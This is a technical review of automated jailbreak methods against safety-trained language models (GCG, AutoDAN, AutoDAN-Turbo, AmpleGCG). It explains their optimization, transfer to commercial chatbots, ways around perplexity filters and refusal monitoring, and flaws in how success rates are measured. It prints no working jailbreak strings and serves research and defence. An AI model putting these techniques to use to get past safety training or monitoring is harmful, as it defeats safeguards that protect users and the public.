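# Automated Universal Jailbreak Search After GCG: AutoDAN, AmpleGCG and Their Successors

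## What GCG does and what it left unsolved

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers first train a chat model such as ChatGPT or Llama 2 to predict text from a huge body of internet writing, a good deal of it objectionable. They then fine-tune it, typically on human ratings of its replies, to refuse requests for things like malware or bomb-making instructions. Jailbreaks work because fine-tuning makes harmful replies unlikely but still possible. Up to 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to find them by automatic search had mostly failed.

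*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changed this by introducing Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A computer search picks the tokens.

### The target reply and the search

Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. They expect that a model that has begun this way will most likely go on to answer. Targeting one particular harmful text would be a poor choice, since a request has many acceptable answers and the suffix would be tied to that request. The target restates the request because a suffix could otherwise produce a bare "sure" by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

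Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and $y_{1:H}$ for the tokens of the target reply. The loss is the negative log-probability of that reply:

$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(y_{1:H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:i-1})$$

The loss is about 6.9 when the model gives the target reply a probability of one in a thousand, and about 0.7 when the probability is one in two. The loss covers only the opening words of the reply, so a low loss does not guarantee a jailbreak, as the AmpleGCG paper later found.

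Lowering the loss is awkward because tokens are discrete. Nobody can nudge a word slightly, the way an attacker nudges a pixel. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows some 640,000 single-token swaps at every step, far too many to try. GCG narrows them down:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at each suffix position, which gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token stood there, and keeps the 256 most promising tokens per position.
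2. From the resulting 5,120 swaps it draws 512 at random.
3. It runs all 512 altered prompts through the model and measures their actual loss.
4. It keeps the best one and starts again, for 500 steps.

The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and a token swap is a large one, so the estimate is often wrong, which is why the third step is needed. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose one position before looking for swaps, whereas GCG considers swaps at all positions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this difference raised the success rate from 45% to 56% for individual requests, and from 35% to 84% for a single suffix shared by many requests.

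"Universal" means that many requests share one suffix. The basic form of GCG runs a new search for each request. The universal form adds up the losses and gradients of many requests and searches for one suffix that lowers the total loss. Zou and colleagues found that it helps to add each new request only after the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. They optimized a suffix over 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others. The search can also sum over several models, provided they divide text into the same tokens.

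Oddly, the 84% for the shared suffix is well above the 56% for suffixes tailored to each request. Perhaps optimizing on many requests at once keeps the search from settling on a quirk of one of them. The two kinds also overlap, since *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* later reported that suffixes optimized on a single request and model can be universal too.

### Erratic transfer and slow searches

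GCG needs gradients, so the attacker must have white-box access to the model's internals. To attack a commercial model, the attacker has to optimize a suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. Zou and colleagues optimized on Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and in one run also on Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes on 388 requests and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of requests on which the attack counted as a success.

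| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| From Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of these suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Gibberish suffixes found on a small open model worked on GPT-4, which was startling in 2023, but they worked unreliably. A suffix optimized on both Vicuna and Guanaco did far better on Claude 1 than one optimized on Vicuna alone, but somewhat worse on GPT-4. Joining three suffixes together more than doubled the Vicuna-only success rate on GPT-3.5 but halved the rate on PaLM 2, and GPT-4 often failed to understand the longer prompt and asked for clarification. The success rate on Claude 2 barely changed.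 Longer searches did not reliably help either. In the run on four models, transfer rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then fell while the loss kept slowly falling, which looks like overfitting to the source models.

Each search was also slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) put it at 20 minutes per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations, enough for 500 steps on two models with 512 tests and one gradient per step. It estimated that GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Slow searches also hampered defenders, because training a model to resist attacks requires a steady supply of new attacks.

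### Gibberish, perplexity and filters

Nothing in GCG's loss rewards sense, so the suffixes come out as a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Perplexity puts a number on that. For a text of $t$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

where a language model supplies the probabilities. In other words, perplexity is one divided by the average probability per token, with the average taken geometrically. Three tokens with probabilities of 1/10, 1/40 and 1/160 average 1/40, so the perplexity is 40. If the average is 1/1,000, the perplexity is 1,000.

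Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is, which doesn't necessarily reflect its meaning or danger. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), a four-word sentence calling a film good scores 137 under the small model GPT-2, and doubling one letter raises the score to 1,045.

Still, perplexity filtering works well against GCG. Jain and colleagues had each model compute the perplexity of its incoming prompts and block any above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests Zou and colleagues wrote to test GCG, so that the filter would not block any of those requests without a suffix. A second version checked each prompt in windows of ten tokens, because a fluent request can lower the average perplexity of a prompt with a strange suffix. Across five models, at most 1% of GCG prompts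 got past the plain filter and practically none got past the windowed one.

The plain filter also wrongly blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter about 9%, rising to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought that blocking one in ten legitimate queries was untenable, and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead of dropping them.

Another test added a perplexity term to GCG's loss so that the attack could try to evade the filters. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, nearly every prompt passed the plain filter but only a fifth passed the windowed one, and the attack was about as weak as sending the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped somewhat. GCG's optimizer could not find suffixes that were fluent and also made the model comply, and in 2023 it was unclear whether a better optimizer could.

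Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, but so did some innocent prompts, including very short phrases, code, mathematics, and misspelled or non-English text. These occasionally exceeded the threshold by a factor of ten. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) raises the same concern about code, mathematics and web addresses. Since the innocent outliers tended to be short and GCG prompts are long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 usable GCG prompts in the test set but missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, because those read like normal English.

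Later attacks exploited that miss. AutoDAN searched for readable text, which would pass these filters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) note in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that fluent attacks can still match the whole-prompt perplexity of ordinary text.

In later papers, "stealth" mostly means a low perplexity score. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attack papers usually compute perplexity with the model under attack, while defence papers use a separate model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that this makes results from different papers impossible to compare.

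### Why success rates disagree

ASR has the same trouble, only worse. Here is GCG against one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, in three studies:

| Study | Requests | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, a suffix per request | 100 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 56% |
| Zou and colleagues, one shared suffix | 100 others from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 84% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | HarmBench | Trained classifier | 31.8% |
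| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 from AdvBench | Refusal phrases | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same 50 | Trained classifier | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same 50 | Language model with a rubric | 18% |

The last three rows come from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which ran GCG for only 250 steps, so its figures should be lower than the original ones. But those three rows differ from one another only in the evaluation procedure.

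The judge decides whether a reply counts as a success. The fastest kind checks for a list of refusal phrases and passes any reply that contains none of them, even nonsense. A trained classifier or a capable language model can instead check whether the reply fulfils the request. Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges with human labels and found that the AdvBench phrase list agreed with people 70% of the time, GPT-4 88%, and their own classifier 93%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a different set of labelled replies and measured 88% agreement for that classifier and 92% for the best of six judges, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions.

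Even a good judge distorts low rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

with $\alpha$ the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose an attack truly works 5% of the time. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5.8% (the lowest that Mu measured on that set) will report about 10%. The errors need not be equal for all attacks, either. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes provoke more rambling replies which judges mistake for compliance, and that would flatter GCG in particular.

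Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, GCG beat AutoDAN by 36% to 4% under the trained classifier but lost by 34% to 64% under the language model. These figures are rough because they come from a single run on 50 requests, but gaps this large in both directions are hard to attribute to noise.

Success rates also depend on the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets per request before the attack counts as failed. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A 1% chance becomes about 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B. The paper's method had 392 sampled replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one.

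They then sent Llama 2 7B plain harmful requests, with no attack, 50 times each at a very random sampling setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply passed the judge. An attack that reports a best-of-50 score should beat that baseline. The bottom row of GCG's own transfer table counts a request as a success if any one suffix works, so its score is also partly due to repeated attempts.

ASR also depends on the target model's settings, including the sampling temperature, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text) and, least obviously, the maximum reply length. Mazeika and colleagues varied only the number of tokens the model could generate before a phrase-list judge checked the reply, and found that this could change ASR by up to 30%. Longer replies gave lower rates, plausibly because a model that starts agreeably may still refuse a few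 sentences later, and a short limit can cut the reply off before the refusal. Earlier papers had not standardized this limit.

Finally, the test sets differ. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly. Many of the instructions overlap, so Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-item subset without near-duplicates. Many also concern information that is easy to look up. In a small trial, half of a sample of 20 could be answered with ten minutes of Google searching.

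HarmBench was an attempt to fix all these problems. It has 510 harmful behaviours, including 100 that depend on a supplied passage of text and 110 that come with an image, and it holds back 410 of the 510 for final testing. Replies are always 512 tokens long, and the model always picks its most likely next token, so results don't vary with random sampling. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even incompetently, which separates the model's willingness from its skill. Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test 18 attacks on 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack.

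They also counted at least nine incompatible evaluation setups in earlier papers. The AutoDAN paper used two of them, both with AdvBench. One used a phrase-list judge, and the other used a GPT judge that was given the prompt and the reply but not a separate description of the harmful behaviour.

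## AutoDAN: evolving readable prompts

Handwritten jailbreaks get past the perplexity filters that stop GCG, but someone has to think of each one, and it may stop working after the next model update. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed AutoDAN to produce readable jailbreaks automatically.

AutoDAN is named after DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a series of role-play prompts that ChatGPT users began sharing in 2022 to get the model to play an assistant with no restrictions. AutoDAN starts with one of these prompts and improves it with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores a population of candidates, recombines the better ones and makes a few random changes.

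### How the search works

A language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) first rewords the seed many times without changing its length. This gives the search a varied population of prompts that all keep the seed's logic.

AutoDAN scores each prompt by how probable it makes a target reply of the kind GCG uses. The fitness of a prompt $J$ is the negative of the loss, $S_J = -L_J$. Computing it requires no gradients, but it requires the model's token probabilities, so in practice the attacker still needs an open model to search on.

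The top 10% of prompts enter the next generation unchanged, which keeps the best score from getting worse. A weighted draw fills the remaining places, and the chance of drawing prompt $J$ is

$$P_J = \frac{e^{S_J}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose three prompts have fitness $S_J$ of −1, −2 and −3. Then $e^{S_J}$ is 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which sum to 0.553, so the selection probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Weak prompts keep a small chance of being selected, which keeps the population varied for longer. Because fitness is a log-probability, $e^{S_J}$ is the probability of the target reply, so a prompt that makes the reply twice as likely is also twice as likely to be selected.

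The draw barely favors higher-scoring prompts when the scores are close together. With fitness scores of −20, −20.1 and −20.2, the chances are 37%, 33% and 30%, which is close to picking at random. This may be what happens on well-defended models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does poorly against Llama 2 with a robust system prompt, and they compare the problem to vanishing gradients, where a training signal becomes too weak to learn from.

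Each selected prompt has a 50% chance of crossover with a partner. AutoDAN cuts both texts at up to five sentence boundaries and gives each piece an equal chance of going to either of the two offspring. Each offspring then has a 1% chance of another rewording by GPT-4.

Swapping whole sentences cannot improve the wording inside them, so the full version of AutoDAN runs five rounds of word replacement for every round of sentence swapping. It scores each word, except very common words and proper nouns, by averaging the fitness of the prompts that contain it. It then averages that result with the word's previous score to smooth out noise. For example, a word found in two prompts with fitness −1 and −2 averages −1.5, and if its previous score was −2.5, its new score is −2. High-scoring words then tend to replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The score is crude because a word gets credit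 for everything else in its prompt. Still, in the loss curves that Liu and colleagues show, the version without word scoring stops improving while the full version continues to improve.

The search stops when the model's reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases, or after 100 iterations. The paper's main judge also checks for refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues warn that evaluating an attack on the metric it optimizes can lead to substantial gaming.

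### Results against GCG

Liu and colleagues ran AutoDAN and GCG on 520 AdvBench requests, with a separate search for each request. They limited GCG to 1,000 steps and used the same stopping rule for both attacks. They measured perplexity with GPT-2.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, ASR | Guanaco 7B, ASR | Llama 2 7B, ASR | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 as judge | Perplexity (Llama 2 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
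| Seed prompt, no search | 34.2% | 36.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 23 |
| GCG | 97.1% | 98.1% | 45.4% | 43.1% | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN without word scoring | 97.3% | 98.3% | 56.2% | 58.5% | 40 |
| Full AutoDAN | 97.7% | 98.5% | 60.8% | 65.6% | 54 |

Almost every attack works on Vicuna and Guanaco, so only Llama 2 separates them. On Llama 2, AutoDAN's prompts have about a twentieth of the perplexity of GCG's, although the search makes them somewhat less fluent, raising perplexity from the seed prompt's 23 to 54.

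The GPT-4 judge gives AutoDAN a higher score than the phrase list does, partly because a model may answer a request and then remark that it is illegal, which the phrase list counts as a refusal. To check the judges, five people labelled 50 replies to GCG's prompts. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 90% of them and the phrase list on 76%. But GPT-4 counted 12 of the replies as successful attacks and the majority counted only seven, so all five disagreements must have been replies that only GPT-4 counted, and the 65.6% may well be too high.

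A perplexity filter did not change AutoDAN's success rates. GCG's rate fell to zero on Llama 2 but remained about 39% on Vicuna and 41% on Guanaco. The Vicuna and Guanaco results are hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' finding that at most 1% of GCG prompts got past a filter with the same kind of threshold.

AutoDAN's prompts also transferred far better between open models:

| Optimized on | Tested on | GCG | AutoDAN |
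|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Guanaco | 11.9% | 70.6% |
| Vicuna | Llama 2 | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Guanaco | Vicuna | 14.0% | 73.7% |
| Guanaco | Llama 2 | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna | 13.7% | 72.9% |
| Llama 2 | Guanaco | 11.5% | 73.1% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that GCG overfits to the gradients of its source model, while readable prompts exploit weaknesses that many models share. That is plausible, but the seed prompt alone works on about 35% of requests to Vicuna and Guanaco, so it accounts for roughly half of AutoDAN's transfer success before any search. AutoDAN hardly transfers to Llama 2, where the seed also fails.

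The AutoDAN paper tests whether the prompts are universal by trying the prompt made for each request on the next 20 requests. AutoDAN succeeded on 81% of these on Vicuna, 79% on Guanaco and 28% on Llama 2, against 31%, 35% and 13% for GCG. On Llama 2, the success rate was less than half of what it was on the requests the prompts were made for. Both this test and the transfer test used GCG suffixes optimized for a single request on a single model, and neither included GCG's universal version, which is optimized over many requests.

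### What the human seed contributes

The ablation adds AutoDAN's components one at a time. The GPT-3.5 column shows the transfer of prompts made on Llama 2.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN seed, no search | 2.3% | 0.4% | – |
| Search from a plainer seed | 27.3% | 30.2% | 838 |
| Search from the DAN seed | 41.5% | 45.4% | 767 |
| With rewording by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 61.9% | 723 |
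| With word scoring | 60.8% | 65.8% | 715 |
| GCG, for comparison | 45.4% | 16.5% | 922 |

The DAN seed adds about 14 percentage points on Llama 2, and the rewording adds another 15. Neither the seed nor the search achieves much alone. Even the plainer seed, a prompt of similar length that tells the model to be an assistant that answers every query, is a human idea. Mazeika and colleagues therefore call AutoDAN semi-automated.

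The rewording matters mostly at the start because later rewrites are rare. In a smaller test on 100 requests, replacing GPT-4's initial variants with random dictionary synonyms cut the success rate from 51% to 33%.

AutoDAN is only a little faster than GCG, taking twelve minutes per request instead of fifteen. At that rate, an attacker or a red team would still need days on one chip to get through AdvBench.

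### Llama 2 and the system prompt

HarmBench reports a much lower success rate for AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B, at 0.5%, or two of its 400 text behaviours. The same requests succeeded 0.8% of the time with no attack. AutoDAN's success rate was also low on the larger Llama 2 models, at 0.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 2.8% for the 70-billion one.

AutoDAN was generally effective, with a success rate of 66.0% on Vicuna 7B and an average of 52.7% across the open models. That average was just behind GCG's 54.3% and ahead of every other attack Mazeika and colleagues tested. Some of it comes from models that often comply without any attack. Zephyr 7B, for instance, complied with 65.8% of plain requests and 75.0% of AutoDAN's.

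The system prompt is the most likely reason for the gap on Llama 2. Liu and colleagues removed it for their tests. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang and colleagues kept a safety system prompt, and they report that AutoDAN's success rate rises from 0% to 32% without one. An attacker who runs an open model can delete the system prompt, so the 60.8% is a fair estimate of how often the attack succeeds when the model's training is the only defense. It is a poor guide to the success rate against a deployed chatbot whose operator has written a safety system prompt.

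Other differences probably contributed. HarmBench uses its own requests and a stricter judge. To save money, it also replaced the commercial models used in several attacks with the open model Mixtral, which may have weakened AutoDAN's rewording. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024), which trains a model to write suffixes, reports a 40% success rate on Llama 2 7B for the version of AutoDAN without word scoring. Even an extended version of GCG had failed on more than half of the 100 requests in that test.

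### The dispute over GPT-3.5

Estimates of how well AutoDAN transfers to GPT-3.5 range from nothing to nearly three-quarters:

| Study | GPT-3.5 version | Optimized on | Judge | Prompt used | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | March 2023 | Llama 2 | Refusal phrases | The request's own | 65.8% |
| Liao and Sun | June 2023 | Llama 2 or Vicuna | Four judges together | The request's own | 2% or 4% |
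| Liao and Sun | January 2024 | Llama 2 or Vicuna | Four judges together | The request's own | 0% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Best of 50 | 72% |

The model version probably explains much of the drop from 65.8%. HarmBench did not run AutoDAN on closed models, but it did run a fixed set of human jailbreak templates similar to DAN. These worked on 24.5% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 but only 2.8% to the November version, while the success rate of plain requests rose from 21.3% to 33.0%. This pattern suggests that OpenAI trained the later version against familiar role-play prompts, the kind from which AutoDAN's prompts are derived. GPT-4 already resisted AutoDAN's prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests, where less than 1% of the full version's prompts transferred.

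The difference in judging methods widens the gap further. The 65.8% figure comes from a phrase list alone, whereas Liao and Sun combined a phrase list with two trained classifiers and GPT-4, and checked the successes by hand.

The 72% comes from a later study with a reasonably strict judge, and neither factor explains it. It depends mostly on how the prompt was selected. Huang and colleagues made 50 prompts, one for each of 50 requests, picked the one that worked on the most requests, and tested it on 50 new requests. They found that fewer than one in ten prompts from such searches are strongly universal, so an attacker who uses whichever prompt the search returns will usually not get one. When the attacker could try all 50 prompts on each request, the rate rose to 96%. Using Llama 3 as the source model may also have helped, but no experiment separates its effect from that of selection.

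The selected prompt also worked on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 28% of those to the reasoning model o3-mini, and only 14% of those to GPT-4. So the low figures are for a typical AutoDAN prompt and the high ones are for the best prompt in a batch. The best prompt matters more to defenders because attackers can share it.

### A cheaper fitness score

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) reran AutoDAN on three newer open models, the largest being Qwen-3.6-27B, and tried a different fitness score. They trained small classifiers (probes) on about 10,000 prompts to predict from a model's internal activations whether it will refuse. The signal appears well before the last layer, so the search can run each candidate through only the first part of the model and keep the prompts that the probe scores as least likely to be refused.

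This cut the time per iteration by up to 72%, with success rates competitive with ordinary AutoDAN, but it requires full access to the model's internals, which AutoDAN does not. On the smaller models the search often reached its ceiling whichever score guided it, while the probe mattered more on the 27-billion-parameter model. That suggests the seed and its variants account for most of the success on easy targets.

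### The other AutoDAN

A second, unrelated method is also called *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It uses gradients to write a readable suffix one token at a time, without a human-written seed. Later papers often call the two methods AutoDAN-Liu and AutoDAN-Zhu.

GCG struggles to produce readable text because it edits a string of fixed length, and changing an early word can spoil the sense of everything after it. Zhu and colleagues build the text from left to right, as a language model does. For each new token $x$ they add two terms:

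$$w \log p(\text{target reply} \mid \text{prompt so far}, x) + \log p(x \mid \text{prompt so far})$$

The first term rewards tokens that make the target reply more likely, the second rewards tokens that read naturally, and the weight $w$ sets the balance between them. As in GCG, a gradient narrows the vocabulary to a shortlist, and the model then computes an exact score for each token on it. However, GCG doesn't account for readability when choosing its shortlist, so the list may contain no natural words.

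Which term has more influence depends on the preceding text. After "by", many words would read naturally, so the second term is similar for all of them and the first determines the choice. After "by inject", hardly anything but "ing" fits, so the second term outweighs the first.

Zhu and colleagues report suffixes that have lower perplexity than typical harmless prompts and transfer better to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than GCG's when both attacks use a single source model. In their tests, GCG with a perplexity term never achieved both readability and a high success rate, which matches Jain and colleagues' earlier finding, but Zhu and colleagues' better optimizer achieved both. Their suffixes also use tactics familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, although the method was not given any.

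### AutoDAN-Turbo: storing strategies

A genetic search starts each request from the same seed, so it doesn't reuse what worked on earlier requests. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps a library of strategies. One language model writes an attack, the target replies, and another model scores the reply. When one attempt scores higher than another, a summarizing model describes what changed, and the description is stored as a strategy. For later attempts, the system looks up strategies that helped when the target gave a similar reply. It needs only the target's text output, so it works directly on closed models.

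The attack's success rate on HarmBench averaged 57.7% across eight models. The runner-up, Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight predefined strategies, averaged 33.1%. The new attack's success rate was 88.5% against GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama 2 7B, it was 34% to 37%, depending on the attacking model, compared with 0.5% for the original AutoDAN.

The system got up to 150 tries per request to reach these rates, though the baselines got the same total number of iterations. It had also built its library partly by attacking the HarmBench requests for five rounds before the final test on them, although HarmBench's rules forbid tuning on its test set. The earlier exposure may not have mattered much, since success fell by less than four points on requests from other datasets. Success also depends on the attacking model's ability. With the same library, the success rate against Llama 3 70B was 41% when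 Llama 2 7B was the attacker and 59% when Llama 3 70B was.

Many of the successful attacks produced low-quality replies. The attack averaged only 0.25 on StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that rates the quality of a harmful reply from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming. If every failure scored zero, the average success would score about 0.43. A target model that follows an elaborate scenario may give a vague or diluted answer, which HarmBench's classifier can still count as a success.

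On Claude 2 and 2.1, the attack scored 3.0% and 1.6%, while plain requests scored 2.0% on both. Anthropic's interface included filters that testers could not switch off, so these figures measure the models and filters together.

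## AmpleGCG: training a model to write suffixes

A GCG search tests well over 100,000 suffixes for each request and keeps only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun examined the discarded suffixes and found that many worked, sometimes when the chosen one did not.

### Why the lowest loss is a poor guide

The loss is the sum over every token of the target reply, so a suffix can have a low loss by making the easy later tokens nearly certain while the hard first token stays unlikely. For a ten-token target reply, suppose suffix A gives the first token a probability of 0.10 and each of the others 0.99, for a loss of $-\ln 0.10 - 9\ln 0.99 \approx 2.39$. Suffix B gives every token 0.75, for a higher loss of $-10\ln 0.75 \approx 2.88$.

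GCG prefers A. But under A, a model that always picks its most likely next token will probably open with a refusal such as "Sorry". The 0.99 probabilities then have no effect, because they apply only once the reply has begun the way the attacker wants. Under B, every target token is the most likely choice, so the model produces the whole target reply.

Liao and Sun found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. When a low-loss suffix failed, the later target tokens were at or near the top of the model's predictions, but the first ranked much lower. They tried giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but this did not solve the problem.

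*AmpleGCG* instead kept every candidate suffix and tried them all. On 30 AdvBench requests, this raised ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 20% to 77%, with an average of about 12,000 working suffixes for each request that succeeded. Those suffixes are less varied than their number suggests, because candidates from the same step differ by only one token. The 20% result also used one try per request, while the 77% result used a huge number, although extra tries take only computing time when the attacker runs the model. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) still uses the idea. It leaves GCG's local search unchanged and changes which suffixes from many short runs it keeps and continues.

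### From saved suffixes to a generator

Trying every candidate still requires a slow search for each new request. AmpleGCG uses the saved suffixes as training data for a language model that writes new ones:

1. Run GCG on many requests and save all the candidates.
2. Test them on the target model and discard those that fail. The judges are a list of refusal phrases and a trained classifier, and both must count the reply as harmful.
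3. Fine-tune a language model on pairs of a request and a suffix that worked for it.
4. Give the trained model a new request and sample many suffixes, using a method that penalizes similar outputs.

The variety in the last step matters. When Liao and Sun used ordinary random sampling instead, 1,000 draws produced only 208 different suffixes.

AmpleGCG trained its generator on 318 of 445 AdvBench requests, the ones for which a search had found working suffixes on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. The generator writes 200 suffixes in about four seconds. The search is much slower and, at the speed reported for Llama 2, would take about 540 hours on one A100 chip to run on all 445 requests.

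### Success on Llama 2 and transfer to GPT

AmpleGCG reached 99% on 100 test requests with 200 suffixes per request:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Suffixes or prompts per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | 1 | 1% |
| GCG, separate searches, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% |
| GCG, one shared suffix | 1 | 39% |
| GCG, shared suffixes saved during the search | 257 | 94% |
| AutoDAN without word scoring | 1 | 40% |
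| AmpleGCG | 50 | 83% |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% |

The first two rows make GCG look worse than it is, because Liao and Sun deliberately included 56 requests that the separate searches had already failed on. The 257 shared suffixes are a better baseline. They come from a single six-hour search and reach 94% without a generator, so most of the gain on Llama 2 comes from trying many suffixes.

The generator helps more with unfamiliar requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions on other topics, the 257 saved suffixes reached an attack success rate of 80%, while AmpleGCG reached 99% with 200 suffixes.

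To attack OpenAI's models, Liao and Sun trained a version on suffixes that worked on four open models, two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. It transferred far more often than GCG, though with more tries:

| Attack | Suffixes per request | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one shared suffix | 1 | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| GCG, saved shared suffixes | 140 | 28% | 56% | 2% |
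| AmpleGCG | 200 | 74% | 92% | 6% |
| AmpleGCG | 400 | 80% | 98% | 12% |

The test used 50 requests, so 12% on GPT-4 is six requests. Transfer also failed between some open models. A generator trained only on Vicuna's suffixes scored 0% on Llama 2 with 100 tries per request.

The newer version of GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak than the older one, and Liao and Sun suspect that OpenAI had traded safety for capability. Perhaps OpenAI instead concentrated on blocking role-play prompts, which had become less effective, and gave less attention to gibberish.

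AmpleGCG's suffixes are as odd as GCG's, and a perplexity filter stops all the unmodified ones. A modified version got past the filter and succeeded on 80% of requests with 100 suffixes, compared with 42% for AutoDAN with one prompt. The filter averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, and the test did not include Jain and colleagues' stronger windowed filter.

### How much of the success is due to repeated tries

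When AmpleGCG succeeded on a Llama 2 request, an average of about 11 of its 200 suffixes worked. A randomly chosen suffix therefore succeeds about 5.5% of the time, far below the headline success rate of 99% and below AutoDAN's 40% with a single prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatched comparisons to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

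If each suffix had an independent 5.5% chance of working, 50 suffixes would succeed on 94% of requests. With 50 suffixes, AmpleGCG succeeded on 83%, even though a larger share of its suffixes worked in that smaller batch. Evidently, some requests have many working suffixes and others have very few.

The published comparison doesn't include a control that tries 200 random gibberish suffixes per request. Without it, we can't tell how much of the success comes from what the generator learned and how much from varying the prompt.

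The number of tries matters to a company that runs a chatbot because each failed try is a harmful request that the company can log. With 11 working suffixes among 200 in random order, an attacker needs about 17 tries on average to find one. That many messages would be unlikely to exceed a limit on message volume, but they might trigger a monitor that counts refused harmful requests. If the company suspended an account after five refusals, the attacker would have roughly a 25% chance of succeeding before the suspension.

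On GPT-4, the 44 requests that never succeeded took 17,600 tries, nearly 3,000 failures for each of the six successes. A monitoring system should easily spot many near-copies of one harmful request with different gibberish at the end. These are estimates from the attempt counts, not tests of a real monitoring system. An attacker could also spread the tries over many accounts or reuse a suffix that had already worked, and monitoring can't protect an open model that the attacker runs privately.

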